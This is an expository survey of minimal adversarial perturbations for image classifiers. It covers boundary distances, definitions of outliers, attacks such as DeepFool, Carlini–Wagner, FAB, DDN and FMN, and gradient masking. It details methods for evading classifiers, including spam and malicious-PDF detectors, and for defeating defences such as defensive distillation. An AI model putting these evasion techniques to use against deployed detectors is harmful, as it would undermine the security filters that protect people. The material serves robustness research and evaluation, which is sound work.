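# Minimal Adversarial Perturbations and the Sensitivity of Classifiers to Outlier Inputs

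## The distance to the decision boundary and what counts as an outlier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier change its answer. In 2013 and 2014, researchers found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make image classifiers with near-human accuracy give wrong answers. The size of the minimal perturbation has since become a common measure of how stable an answer is, because it equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where the answer changes.

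One would naturally expect outliers, meaning inputs unlike most of the data, to lie closer to the decision boundary than other inputs. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, took as a premise that examples representative of a dataset should be harder to perturb into another class. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "outlier" means, and researchers have used the word in several senses.

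### Logits, norms and the formal problem

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Much of this work began on MNIST, a small benchmark of handwritten digits. Each MNIST image is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, so it is a vector x of 784 brightness values, usually from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score for each class from x, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Converting the logits to probabilities doesn't change their order. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another, which is where the two highest logits are equal.

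A perturbation δ is a vector added to x, with the same number of coordinates. Its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ0 norm counts the coordinates that change, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which is common in this literature, lets every pixel change by up to 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. Small ℓ∞ perturbations typically spread over the whole image, unlike small ℓ0 perturbations, which change only a few pixels.

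The problem is then:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to class(x + δ) ≠ class(x), with x + δ a valid input.

For images the last condition keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The minimum is the boundary distance of x under the chosen norm.

Some studies use the true label in this formula instead of the model's own prediction. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, for example, require only that the class of x + δ differ from the true label. The two versions agree wherever the model is right. Where it is wrong, the true-label version gives a distance of zero, since the input needs no perturbation, while the predicted-class version gives a positive number. So if a model makes more mistakes on odd inputs, the true-label version will put those inputs closer to the boundary before any attack has run.

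### A case with an exact answer

A linear classifier with two classes computes a single score, w·x + b, and answers according to its sign. To reach the boundary from x, δ has to satisfy w·δ = −(w·x + b). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, so ‖δ‖ cannot be smaller than

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The shortest perturbation that moves x to the boundary is δ = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖², which lies along w, perpendicular to the boundary.

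Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), with no limits on the coordinates. The score w·x + b is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and the length of w is 5, so the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 20/5 = 4. The minimal perturbation is (−2.4, −3.2), which moves x to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. That point is a tie, so changing the answer takes a slightly larger perturbation. For this reason, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which extends this calculation to neural networks, lengthens the final perturbation by 2%.

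Other norms give other distances for the same x, so a boundary distance means little unless the norm is known. Under ℓ∞, dividing the score by the sum of the absolute weights, 7, gives a distance of about 2.86, and both coordinates move by that amount. Under ℓ1, dividing the score by the largest weight, 4, gives a distance of 5, all of it in the second coordinate. Under ℓ0, the distance is 1, because changing either coordinate far enough reaches the boundary.

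With more than two classes, the predicted class has a separate boundary with each other class. For a linear classifier, the distance to each boundary is the gap between the two classes' logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these. Because it depends on the weights as well as the logits, a large logit gap doesn't guarantee a large distance, and the nearest boundary may not be the one with the class that has the second-highest logit. For example, if one class's logit is 2 below the predicted class's and the weight difference has length 1, the boundary is at distance 2. If another class's logit is 3 below but the weight difference has length 6, the boundary is at distance 0.5.

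### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The logits of a deep network are nonlinear functions of the input, so the decision boundary is curved and no simple formula gives the distance to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called computing this distance exactly a hard problem in general and approximated it instead. Most later methods also search step by step, following the gradient of the network's output, and can stop at a point on the boundary that is not the nearest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though they believe it comes close.

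A successful attack gives only an upper bound on an input's distance to the decision boundary. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.9 that changes the class, the boundary distance is at most 0.9. If a second attack finds one of size 0.6, the bound drops to 0.6, but the true distance could still be 0.2. The adversarial distance, which is the size of the smallest successful perturbation that an attack found, is therefore greater than or equal to the boundary distance. Establishing a lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation smaller than that bound changes the class.

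When comparing ordinary inputs with outliers, how much an attack overestimates the distance to the decision boundary matters less than whether it does so equally for both groups. A 10% overestimate everywhere leaves the comparison intact, but if the attack gets stuck more often on one group, that group looks more robust than it is. This bias can't be detected from the adversarial distances alone.

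### Two aims, two kinds of attack

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the study of such attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first released in 2013) showed that a gradient-based attack also worked against nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks, including detectors of malicious PDF files. This contradicted the idea, which had become popular after the spam studies, that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better.

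Their attacker tries to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer, but may move an input no further than a preset distance. They advised against an attack that only just crosses the boundary, since a defender could stop it by slightly adjusting the decision threshold.

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know what deep networks had learned and did not have an opponent in mind. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected that the smallest change that altered the predicted class would also visibly alter the object or its background. Instead, the changes were nearly invisible. On MNIST, perturbations with a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly.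 Random noise does less damage because, in 784 dimensions, it falls mostly in directions that have little effect on the classification, whereas a minimal perturbation is a worst case.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attack software, divides current methods into fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack looks for a misclassification within a preset perturbation size ε, and is usually scored by the share of inputs on which it succeeds. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification and returns a distance for each input. It is usually scored by the mean or median distance, where the median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. They think minimal perturbations suit the study of a model's sensitivity,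 while high-confidence attacks suit a security assessment. The question about outliers concerns sensitivity, and a fixed budget of ε = 1 would not distinguish an input at distance 0.01 from one at distance 0.9, because the attack can succeed on both.

### From single distances to a robustness curve

A model's accuracy at a perturbation budget ε is the share of inputs whose distance to the decision boundary exceeds ε, with a distance of zero for inputs that the model already gets wrong. A list of these distances therefore gives the accuracy at every budget. For example, if five inputs have distances 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1, accuracy is 80% with no perturbation, 60% at ε = 0.3, 20% at ε = 0.5, and zero from ε = 1.1 onward. Plotting accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve, which *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed as a replacement for results at a single budget. Security researchers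 had already been drawing "security evaluation curves" on much the same principle. Since attacks overestimate distances, a measured curve can lie above the true one but never below it.

The curve matters because the ranking of models can change along it. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) give an example in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that involves adversarial training, in which a model is trained on perturbed inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried a version of this on MNIST, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that generating the perturbations took too much computation to be practical at the time. By 2020 it was one of several standard defences. Risse and colleagues compared small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in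 ten classes. The table gives the share of images still classified correctly under ℓ∞ attack, converted from their error rates.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest budget but below both other defences at the largest. These models are old and weak, but the rankings of current models also change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ budget, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

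Researchers often summarize the curve with one number. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, defined a classifier's robustness as its average boundary distance over the data. They distinguished this from accuracy and from the margin of a support vector machine, which is the boundary distance of the closest training point. Their example uses tiny images that contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. All pixels of the vertical-line images are brighter by a small constant a, and all pixels of the horizontal-line images are darker by a. A linear classifier that only adds up brightness gets every image right however small a is, but with d pixels its boundary distance is only √d·a, or 0.1 for a 2 × 2 image with a = 0.05. The perturbation that changes the classifier's answer doesn't move the line.

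An average says nothing about which inputs lie close to the boundary, though, and that is what the claim about outliers concerns.

### Four meanings of "outlier"

An unusual input need not lie near the boundary. Suppose that, for the earlier linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, most inputs in one class cluster around (3, 4), at distance 4 from the boundary. An input at (30, 40) is an extreme outlier, but its distance from the boundary is 49. An input at (43, −26) is 50 units from the cluster in a direction parallel to the boundary, so its distance from the boundary is still 4. An input at (0.9, 1.2) is only 3.5 units from the cluster, but it lies towards the other class, and its distance from the boundary is 0.5. Deep networks are not linear, so they may behave differently, but the claim that outliers are especially vulnerable needs separate evidence for each sense of "outlier".

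Papers use "outlier" differently, so two studies of outliers may have no inputs in common. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes a usage in which an outlier is a rare member of the normal population, such as a LaPerm, a rare breed, among cats, while a dog among cats is an anomaly. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) use "outlier" together with "out-of-distribution" for inputs from outside the population, and call the rare members atypical.

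**Low-density inputs.** Here an outlier is an input x at which the probability density p(x) of the data falls below some threshold. Density depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that an invertible change of representation, which loses no information, can reverse the ranking of points by density or make the density equal everywhere. In high dimensions, the point of highest density can also be far from typical samples. A standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all of its samples lie about 28 units away. Density models trained on CIFAR-10 have also failed to flag photographs of house numbers as outliers. A result about low-density inputs is therefore specific to the density model and representation used.

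**Atypical examples** belong to the data distribution but lie in its thin tail, such as a digit in unusual handwriting or an animal seen from a strange angle. Seedat and colleagues define them as examples whose probability is very small but not zero. They have a correct label, so a model can be right or wrong about them. Seedat and colleagues advise keeping such examples and perhaps gathering more.

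**Ambiguous and mislabelled examples.** A mislabelled example may be a perfectly ordinary image with the wrong label. Seedat and colleagues describe mislabelling as a change in the link between input and label that leaves the distribution of inputs the same. Under the true-label version of the problem, a model that correctly recognises such an image has a distance of zero, because its prediction already differs from the recorded label. Other examples are ambiguous. Carlini and colleagues found sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, that look just like ankle boots. Any sensible boundary between the two classes has to pass near such pictures, so a short distance there need not be a defect of the model.

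**Out-of-distribution inputs** come from a different source than the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates shifts in meaning, where the input belongs to no class the model knows, from shifts in appearance, where the class is familiar but the style or image quality is not. A pixelated 7 still has a correct label, but a photograph of a dog shown to a digit classifier does not, so the photograph's distance to the boundary measures only how much it must change for the model to switch from one arbitrary label to another. The paper also counts adversarial examples as a shift in appearance, which makes it easy to confuse the claim that perturbed inputs are outliers with the claim that outliers are easy to perturb.

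Memorised examples, which a model classifies correctly only because it was trained on them, overlap with all four. To find likely cases, Carlini and colleagues looked for images that an ensemble of models classified confidently, but that lay close to the decision boundary and did poorly under a training method that limits the influence of any single example. Some of the Fashion-MNIST "shirts" they found look like dresses or shorts.

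That search used adversarial distance as one of its criteria. Carlini and colleagues treat adversarial distance as one of five scores for how well a dataset represents an example, and decline to define an outlier in advance. This is a reasonable way to explore a dataset, but it cannot test the claim on its own because it already counts inputs near the boundary as outliers. A test needs a second score, computed independently of the boundary, to compare with the distances.

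## Gradient-based methods for finding the smallest perturbation

Researchers compare outliers with ordinary inputs by their distance to the decision boundary, which for deep networks they usually get from an attack. An attacker with the network's weights can compute gradients, which give the rate at which each logit changes with each pixel. Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and these passes make up most of an attack's computation.

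Szegedy and colleagues' original method minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss, then repeated the minimisation with different weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this took more than 50 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on a 2015 laptop, while their own method, DeepFool, took 1.1 seconds. Most later attacks build on one of these two methods.

### DeepFool

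DeepFool applies the exact formula for linear classifiers again and again. At the current point, it approximates each logit by a linear function with the same value and the same gradient. With gradients in place of weight vectors, the estimated ℓ2 distance to each rival class's boundary is

logit gap / ‖difference between the two logits' gradients‖.

DeepFool moves to the closest of these estimated boundaries, recomputes the logits and gradients there, and repeats until the class changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps.

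Suppose rival class B's logit is 2 below that of the predicted class, and the difference between their gradients has norm 4. For the runner-up, C, both values are 1. B's boundary is an estimated 2/4 = 0.5 away and C's is 1/1 = 1 away, so DeepFool steps towards B, even though the network assigns C a higher probability. For ℓ∞, the divisor changes as it does for a linear classifier. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that DeepFool has no targeted version, so the attacker can't choose which wrong class results, though later researchers have adapted it to allow this.

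In the original experiments, DeepFool typically needed fewer than three steps. Its perturbations on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, averaged 0.19% of the length of the image vector, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. That comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage, because the single-step method used the same step size for every image, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. DeepFool's advantage over Szegedy and colleagues' slower method was small, with perturbations of 2.3% versus 2.4% on one CIFAR-10 network and 20% versus 25% on a small MNIST network.

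Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that a crude attack can mislead researchers about how training affects robustness. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on single-step adversarial examples and tracked its robustness with both the single-step attack and DeepFool. The single-step attack exaggerated the improvement and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

DeepFool, however, does not always find the smallest perturbation. For example, a classifier with two inputs and score f = 1 − x₁x₂ switches class where x₁x₂ = 1. At the point (0, 1), the score is 1 and the gradient is (−1, 0), so DeepFool steps to (1, 1), which lies exactly on the boundary at distance 1. The nearest boundary point is about (0.72, 1.38), at distance 0.82, so DeepFool's perturbation is 22% too long. More iterations wouldn't help, because the procedure stops once it reaches the boundary.

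### Pulling the perturbation back towards the input

If pixel limits don't constrain it, a minimal ℓ2 perturbation ends on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. If it met the boundary at any other angle, moving its endpoint along the boundary could make it shorter. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, checked whether DeepFool's perturbations had both properties on CIFAR-10 networks.

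DeepFool's perturbations for a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, were typically longer than necessary, even in the direction it had chosen. Many still fooled the network when shrunk to about 90% of their length. A minimal perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so the cosine of its angle to the boundary's normal is 1. For DeepFool's perturbations, the cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 on the ResNet-18, or an angle of about 82 degrees. It was 0.21 on a WideResNet-28-10, a larger network.

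Their correction, SuperDeepFool, adds one operation. DeepFool runs until the class changes, at some point x̃. The attack then computes the gradient difference w at x̃, which approximates the boundary's normal, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

x ← x₀ + [(x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖²] w,

where x₀ is the original input. If the boundary were flat, this would be the closest point on it. Because it curves, the new point may fall short, in which case DeepFool runs again from there.

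In the example above, the boundary's normal at (1, 1) points along (1, 1), 45 degrees from the perturbation (1, 0). The projection gives (0.5, 1.5), where the product is 0.75 and the class has not yet changed. A second run of DeepFool crosses the boundary at distance 0.85 and a third at distance 0.82, which matches the true minimum to two decimals.

On the WideResNet, the correction cut the median distance from 0.26 to 0.09 but raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 25. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried projecting after every step, or several times in a row, and got longer perturbations. They speculated that repeated projection undoes DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

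A perturbation can have both properties without being minimal. If an input has one boundary at distance 1 on its left and another at distance 3 on its right, the shortest path to each boundary is perpendicular to it, and a search that starts to the right can converge to the perturbation of size 3.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, had used a similar projection four years earlier, in smaller doses. Their attack, FAB, linearises the network at the current point and picks the nearest boundary by DeepFool's ratio. It then finds two points on that estimated boundary, the one closest to the current point and the one closest to the original input, and moves to a weighted average of the two. The weight on the second point is

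α = d_current / (d_current + d_original), up to a preset cap,

where the two d's are the distances from the current point and from the original input to the estimated boundary. When the current point is already close to the boundary, α is small and the attack stays nearby, where the linear approximation is most accurate.

Each time FAB crosses the boundary, it records the perturbation if it is the shortest so far, moves 10% of the way back to the original input and continues from there. This takes it along the boundary towards the original input. From (1, 1) in the example, it would move back to (0.9, 1) and next cross the boundary at distance 0.92, ignoring the small overshoot that FAB normally adds to each step. After the last iteration, a short search along the line to the original input removes most of the remaining excess distance. FAB can also restart from random points near the input,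 which may lead it to a closer part of the boundary.

FAB also handles pixel limits more carefully than DeepFool. For example, suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.5, and the boundary is where they add up to 1.8. The shortest route to the boundary adds 0.2 to each pixel, but this takes the first to 1.1, above the limit of 1. DeepFool would clip it to 1, leaving a total of 1.7, short of the boundary. FAB accounts for the limits when it computes the perturbation, so it adds 0.1 to the first pixel and 0.3 to the second. The difference should matter most for datasets such as MNIST, where many pixels are fully black or white.

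*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) introduced the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from an input that the network already misclassifies, finds the decision boundary between that input and the original, and then moves along the boundary to get closer to the original. At each step, it uses the gradient of the logit difference to determine which way the boundary runs. The paper argues that gradients near the boundary are fairly reliable, while a search that starts far from it may get stuck where they are not. The attack covers the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It needs a suitable starting point, since a poor one could lead it to a distant part of the boundary.

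### The Carlini–Wagner penalty

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the weighted sum. For a chosen target class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0),

where Zᵢ is the logit of class i. The function f is the lead of the strongest other class over the target, and it falls to zero once the target catches up. Replacing the 0 by a negative number makes the attack look for a more confident misclassification.

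Carlini and Wagner keep each pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1 by setting it to ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising w, a new variable that can take any value. If the objective clipped the pixels instead, a pixel outside this range would have a gradient of zero, so the search could not bring it back.

They chose f after comparing seven candidates, which differed by up to a factor of three in the distances they produced on MNIST. Cross-entropy, the loss that earlier attacks had used, performed worst. It depends on the network's probabilities, which barely change when an image that the network classifies with confidence is slightly altered. Its gradient averaged about one millionth near such an image, but about a half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, when it drives the search toward any misclassification, almost regardless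 of distance. Logits change almost linearly during the search, so a single c can work throughout.

The right c still differs from input to input, but it can be calculated in the linear case. If the logit gap is g and the gradient difference has norm m, moving a distance s in the best direction reduces the gap to g − ms. The attack then minimises s² + c·max(0, g − ms). When c is below 2g/m², the minimum is at s = cm/2, short of the boundary. When c is at least 2g/m², the minimum is at the boundary, where s = g/m. In the earlier example, c must be at least 0.25 to reach rival B's boundary and at least 2 to reach rival C's. With c = 1, the search would reach B's boundary but stop halfway to C's.

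For real networks, Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that works, running up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value. The version in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) keeps the closest adversarial example found across all the values it tries. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, recorded the best c for each MNIST image and found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, which differ by a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed larger values. Using one c for a whole dataset would save time, but it would overstate the distances of some inputs and find no adversarial example for others.

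The size of the perturbation found also depends on the choice of target. An untargeted version of f tracks only the highest-scoring alternative class, so in the example the attack would start towards C. If the directions to B and C are perpendicular, it would stop at C's boundary, at distance 1, although the true minimum is 0.5. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by targeting every other class in turn and keeping the closest result. This takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they used a sample of 100 targets instead.

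Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack penalises every pixel change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all the changes are below it. Penalising only the largest change makes the search oscillate, because as one pixel's change shrinks, another's grows past it.

Carlini and Wagner reported that their attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool, with average ℓ2 distances of 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. Rony and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same CIFAR-10 architecture and the same ImageNet model, Inception v3. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 0.15 and DeepFool 0.18. On ImageNet, DeepFool did better, averaging 0.38 against 0.47, though it failed on 1.5% of the images. But on a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, DeepFool did much worse again, averaging 0.51 against 0.13.

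Part of the disagreement may come from targeting, since Rony and colleagues ran the untargeted version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The two teams also used different code for both attacks. Cinà and colleagues later found that implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results, and identified five programming errors in published attack code. Whatever the cause, DeepFool's overestimate varies so much between networks that no constant factor can correct for it.

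### Adjusting the penalty or the radius during the search

The Carlini–Wagner attack starts a new search for every value of the penalty weight c. A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight within a single search, raising it while the predicted class stays the same and lowering it once the class has changed. In the linear case the weight should settle at 2g/m², where the gradients of the misclassification penalty and the squared distance cancel at the decision boundary. An augmented Lagrangian adds a second penalty that grows faster than the constraint violation, which helps the search converge.

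*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the textbook augmented Lagrangian method, which completes a minimisation before each multiplier update, was too inefficient to compete with existing attacks. The paper's attack, ALMA, updates both the perturbation and the multiplier at every step. It also smooths the multiplier with a moving average and adapts the step size to the distance measure. Because the distance is a term in the objective, ALMA works with measures of visual similarity as well as the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.

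Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) also updates the perturbation and the multiplier together. It handles the norm in a separate "proximal" step, which has an exact solution even where the norm has no gradient. This is useful for the ℓ1 norm, which has no gradient wherever a pixel's change is zero.

Rony and colleagues did without a penalty. In their attack, DDN (for "decoupled direction and norm"), the gradient decides only the direction of the perturbation, and a separate rule sets its length ε. Each iteration has three parts:

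1. Take a step along the gradient of the cross-entropy, after rescaling the gradient to a preset length, so that a tiny gradient moves the point as far as a large one.
2. Reduce ε by 5% if the network misclassified the current point, and increase it by 5% if not.
3. Rescale the whole perturbation to length ε and clip the pixels to their valid range.

The attack returns the shortest perturbation that worked. The 5% step is calculated so that a hundred iterations are just about enough to reach the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. Starting from ε = 1, a hundred reductions in a row give 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about one and a half of the 255 steps of brightness in a single pixel. Once the direction is right, ε goes back and forth across the boundary, and each pair of moves multiplies it by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the search becomes finer and finer.

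On MNIST, DDN came within 5% of the Carlini–Wagner attack's distances using 100 gradients per image, while Carlini–Wagner used about 54,000. On ImageNet, DDN took less than ten minutes for 1,000 images, while Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours, and DDN found smaller perturbations.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) introduced FMN, which extends this approach to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. FMN alternates between two steps. One looks for the most confident misclassification within radius ε, and the other adapts ε, shrinking it as long as the network misclassifies the point. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), the search begins at the original input with no limit on the radius, so it can explore freely at first. Unlike the Brendel–Bethge attack, FMN needs no misclassified starting point. Pintor reports that it clearly outperforms earlier attacks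 on the three added norms and performs comparably on ℓ2. Specialised attacks for changing very few pixels, such as σ-zero, have since appeared.

### Cost and settings

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran seven of these attacks on the same networks. The table shows their results for a standard ImageNet network and an MNIST network trained to be robust. "Success" is the share of images for which the attack found any adversarial example.

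| Attack | ImageNet ResNet-50: median ℓ2 distance | Gradients per image | Robust MNIST network: success | Median ℓ2 distance | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 93.4% | 5.31 | 43 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.21 | 82,667 | 4.6% | none | 90,000 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.46 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 900 | 99.98% | 3.34 | 10,000 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 1.34 | 1,000 |
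| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 100% | 1.26 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 100% | 1.37 | 52 |

On the ImageNet network, four attacks find nearly the same median perturbation size, even though the computation they use differs by a factor of 27. This is some evidence that they are near the true minimum, though they could all be missing the same closer part of the decision boundary. The medians differ much more on the robust network, where FAB's is more than two and a half times ALMA's and DeepFool's is more than four times ALMA's.

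The number of iterations matters more on the robust network too. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cut it from 1,000 to 100, FMN's success rate fell from 89% to 68%, and ALMA's median distance quadrupled. SuperDeepFool has no fixed number of iterations, because it stops when its own condition is met. The Carlini–Wagner attack failed on most images with settings carried over from Rony and colleagues, so the 4.6% may reflect poor settings as much as a weakness of the method. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) lists FMN's loss, initial step size, step-size schedule and update rule as inputs to the attack, and proposes to tune them automatically.

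These figures come from the team that developed SuperDeepFool, and Cinà and colleagues point out that new attacks routinely beat their predecessors in the papers that introduce them. Iteration counts can also mislead. FAB's 1,000 iterations on MNIST took 10,000 gradients, presumably because each iteration needs a gradient for each of the ten classes. When Scionis and colleagues divided a fixed number of passes among many attacks, they gave some of them only 100 to 200 each out of a possible 1,000, because running them longer rarely shortened the perturbation.

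Rony and colleagues' results for an adversarially trained MNIST network suggest that running more than one attack is worthwhile. The average distance was 4.96 for DeepFool, 2.08 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 1.84 for DDN. Taking the shortest of the three perturbations for each image reduced the average to 1.69, so DDN did not find the shortest one for every image.

### Masked gradients

All of these attacks use the gradient at a point to help locate the boundary. Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes the gradient unreliable for this purpose without moving the boundary much. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several forms. Gradients can shatter when the model includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. They can also be random because the model is random, or they can vanish.

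Suppose masking flattens rival B's logit around the input, so that the gradient difference has norm 0.04 instead of 4. The gap is still 2 and the boundary is still 0.5 away, but DeepFool's estimate rises from 0.5 to 50. The attack then steps far beyond the boundary and reports a perturbation many times too long. A penalty method would more likely stay where it is and report a failure, but both results make the model look more robust than it is.

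Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, unintentionally blocked some attacks by making gradients vanish. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, usually 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. Carlini and Wagner found that this made the logits about 80 times larger than usual, which pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients rounded to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. Attacks that relied on the probabilities, including DeepFool, stalled, and early tests put their success rate at 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses logits, succeeded on every image. The average size of its perturbations rose from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10, so the defence offered some protection, but far less than the early tests had suggested.

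Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no prediction or boundary distance, so an attack should still return the same perturbation. DeepFool's ratio stays the same if it is computed from logits, because the gap and the gradient grow by the same factor. Croce and Hein proved that FAB returns the same perturbation after any such rescaling, and showed that attacks based on cross-entropy lack this property. DDN's rescaled steps also help with small gradients, but not with gradients that have already rounded to zero.

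If a model has a rounding step, attackers can run the real model on the forward pass and substitute a smooth approximation on the backward pass, as Rony and colleagues describe. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, such adaptations defeated several defences shortly after a major machine-learning conference accepted them in 2018. Gradient attacks can also fall short on ordinary networks. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) used an attack without gradient descent on ReLU networks, which are linear within each of many small regions. In some cases, it showed a network to be significantly less robust than the Carlini–Wagner attack and a standard fixed-budget attack had indicated.

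How a study counts failed attacks also affects the distances it reports. Rony and colleagues leave failures out of their average, but in their median they count each failure as the distance from the image to a uniform grey one. If an attack fails mostly on typical images, the average for those images covers only the easier cases and makes them look closer to the decision boundary than they are. Counting failures as large distances makes them look farther away.

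Vanishing gradients could also create a false difference between outliers and typical inputs. The gradient of the cross-entropy is smallest where the network is most confident. If the network is more confident about typical inputs than about outliers, an attack that stalls on small gradients will overestimate the distance to the decision boundary more for typical inputs. Outliers would then seem closer even if the true distances were equal. An attack that uses logits or rescales its gradients is much less prone to this error.

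## Changing few pixels and searching with labels alone

The attacks described so far use the gradients of the network's output and of the perturbation's size. Under the ℓ0 norm, the size has no useful gradient. If an attacker can see only the model's predicted class, they can't compute the gradient of the network's output.

### A smooth substitute for the count

Changing an input value by 0.01 adds 1 to the ℓ0 count, and so does changing it by 0.5. Because the count is flat between the two, its gradient there is zero and can't be used to find which values the attack could leave unchanged. Trying every combination is impractical, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) and there are more than two quadrillion ways to choose five of them. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general.

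Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth function:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, a change of 0.03 adds 0.47, and a change of 0.003 adds 0.01. The slope is steepest for changes of about 0.02 and nearly zero for large ones, so gradient descent shrinks the small changes and mostly leaves the large ones unchanged.

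The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of input values, plus a penalty based on the logit gap. The penalty applies whenever the network classifies the image correctly. While the image is misclassified, the attack reduces only the count. It therefore doesn't need to search for a weight like Carlini and Wagner's c.

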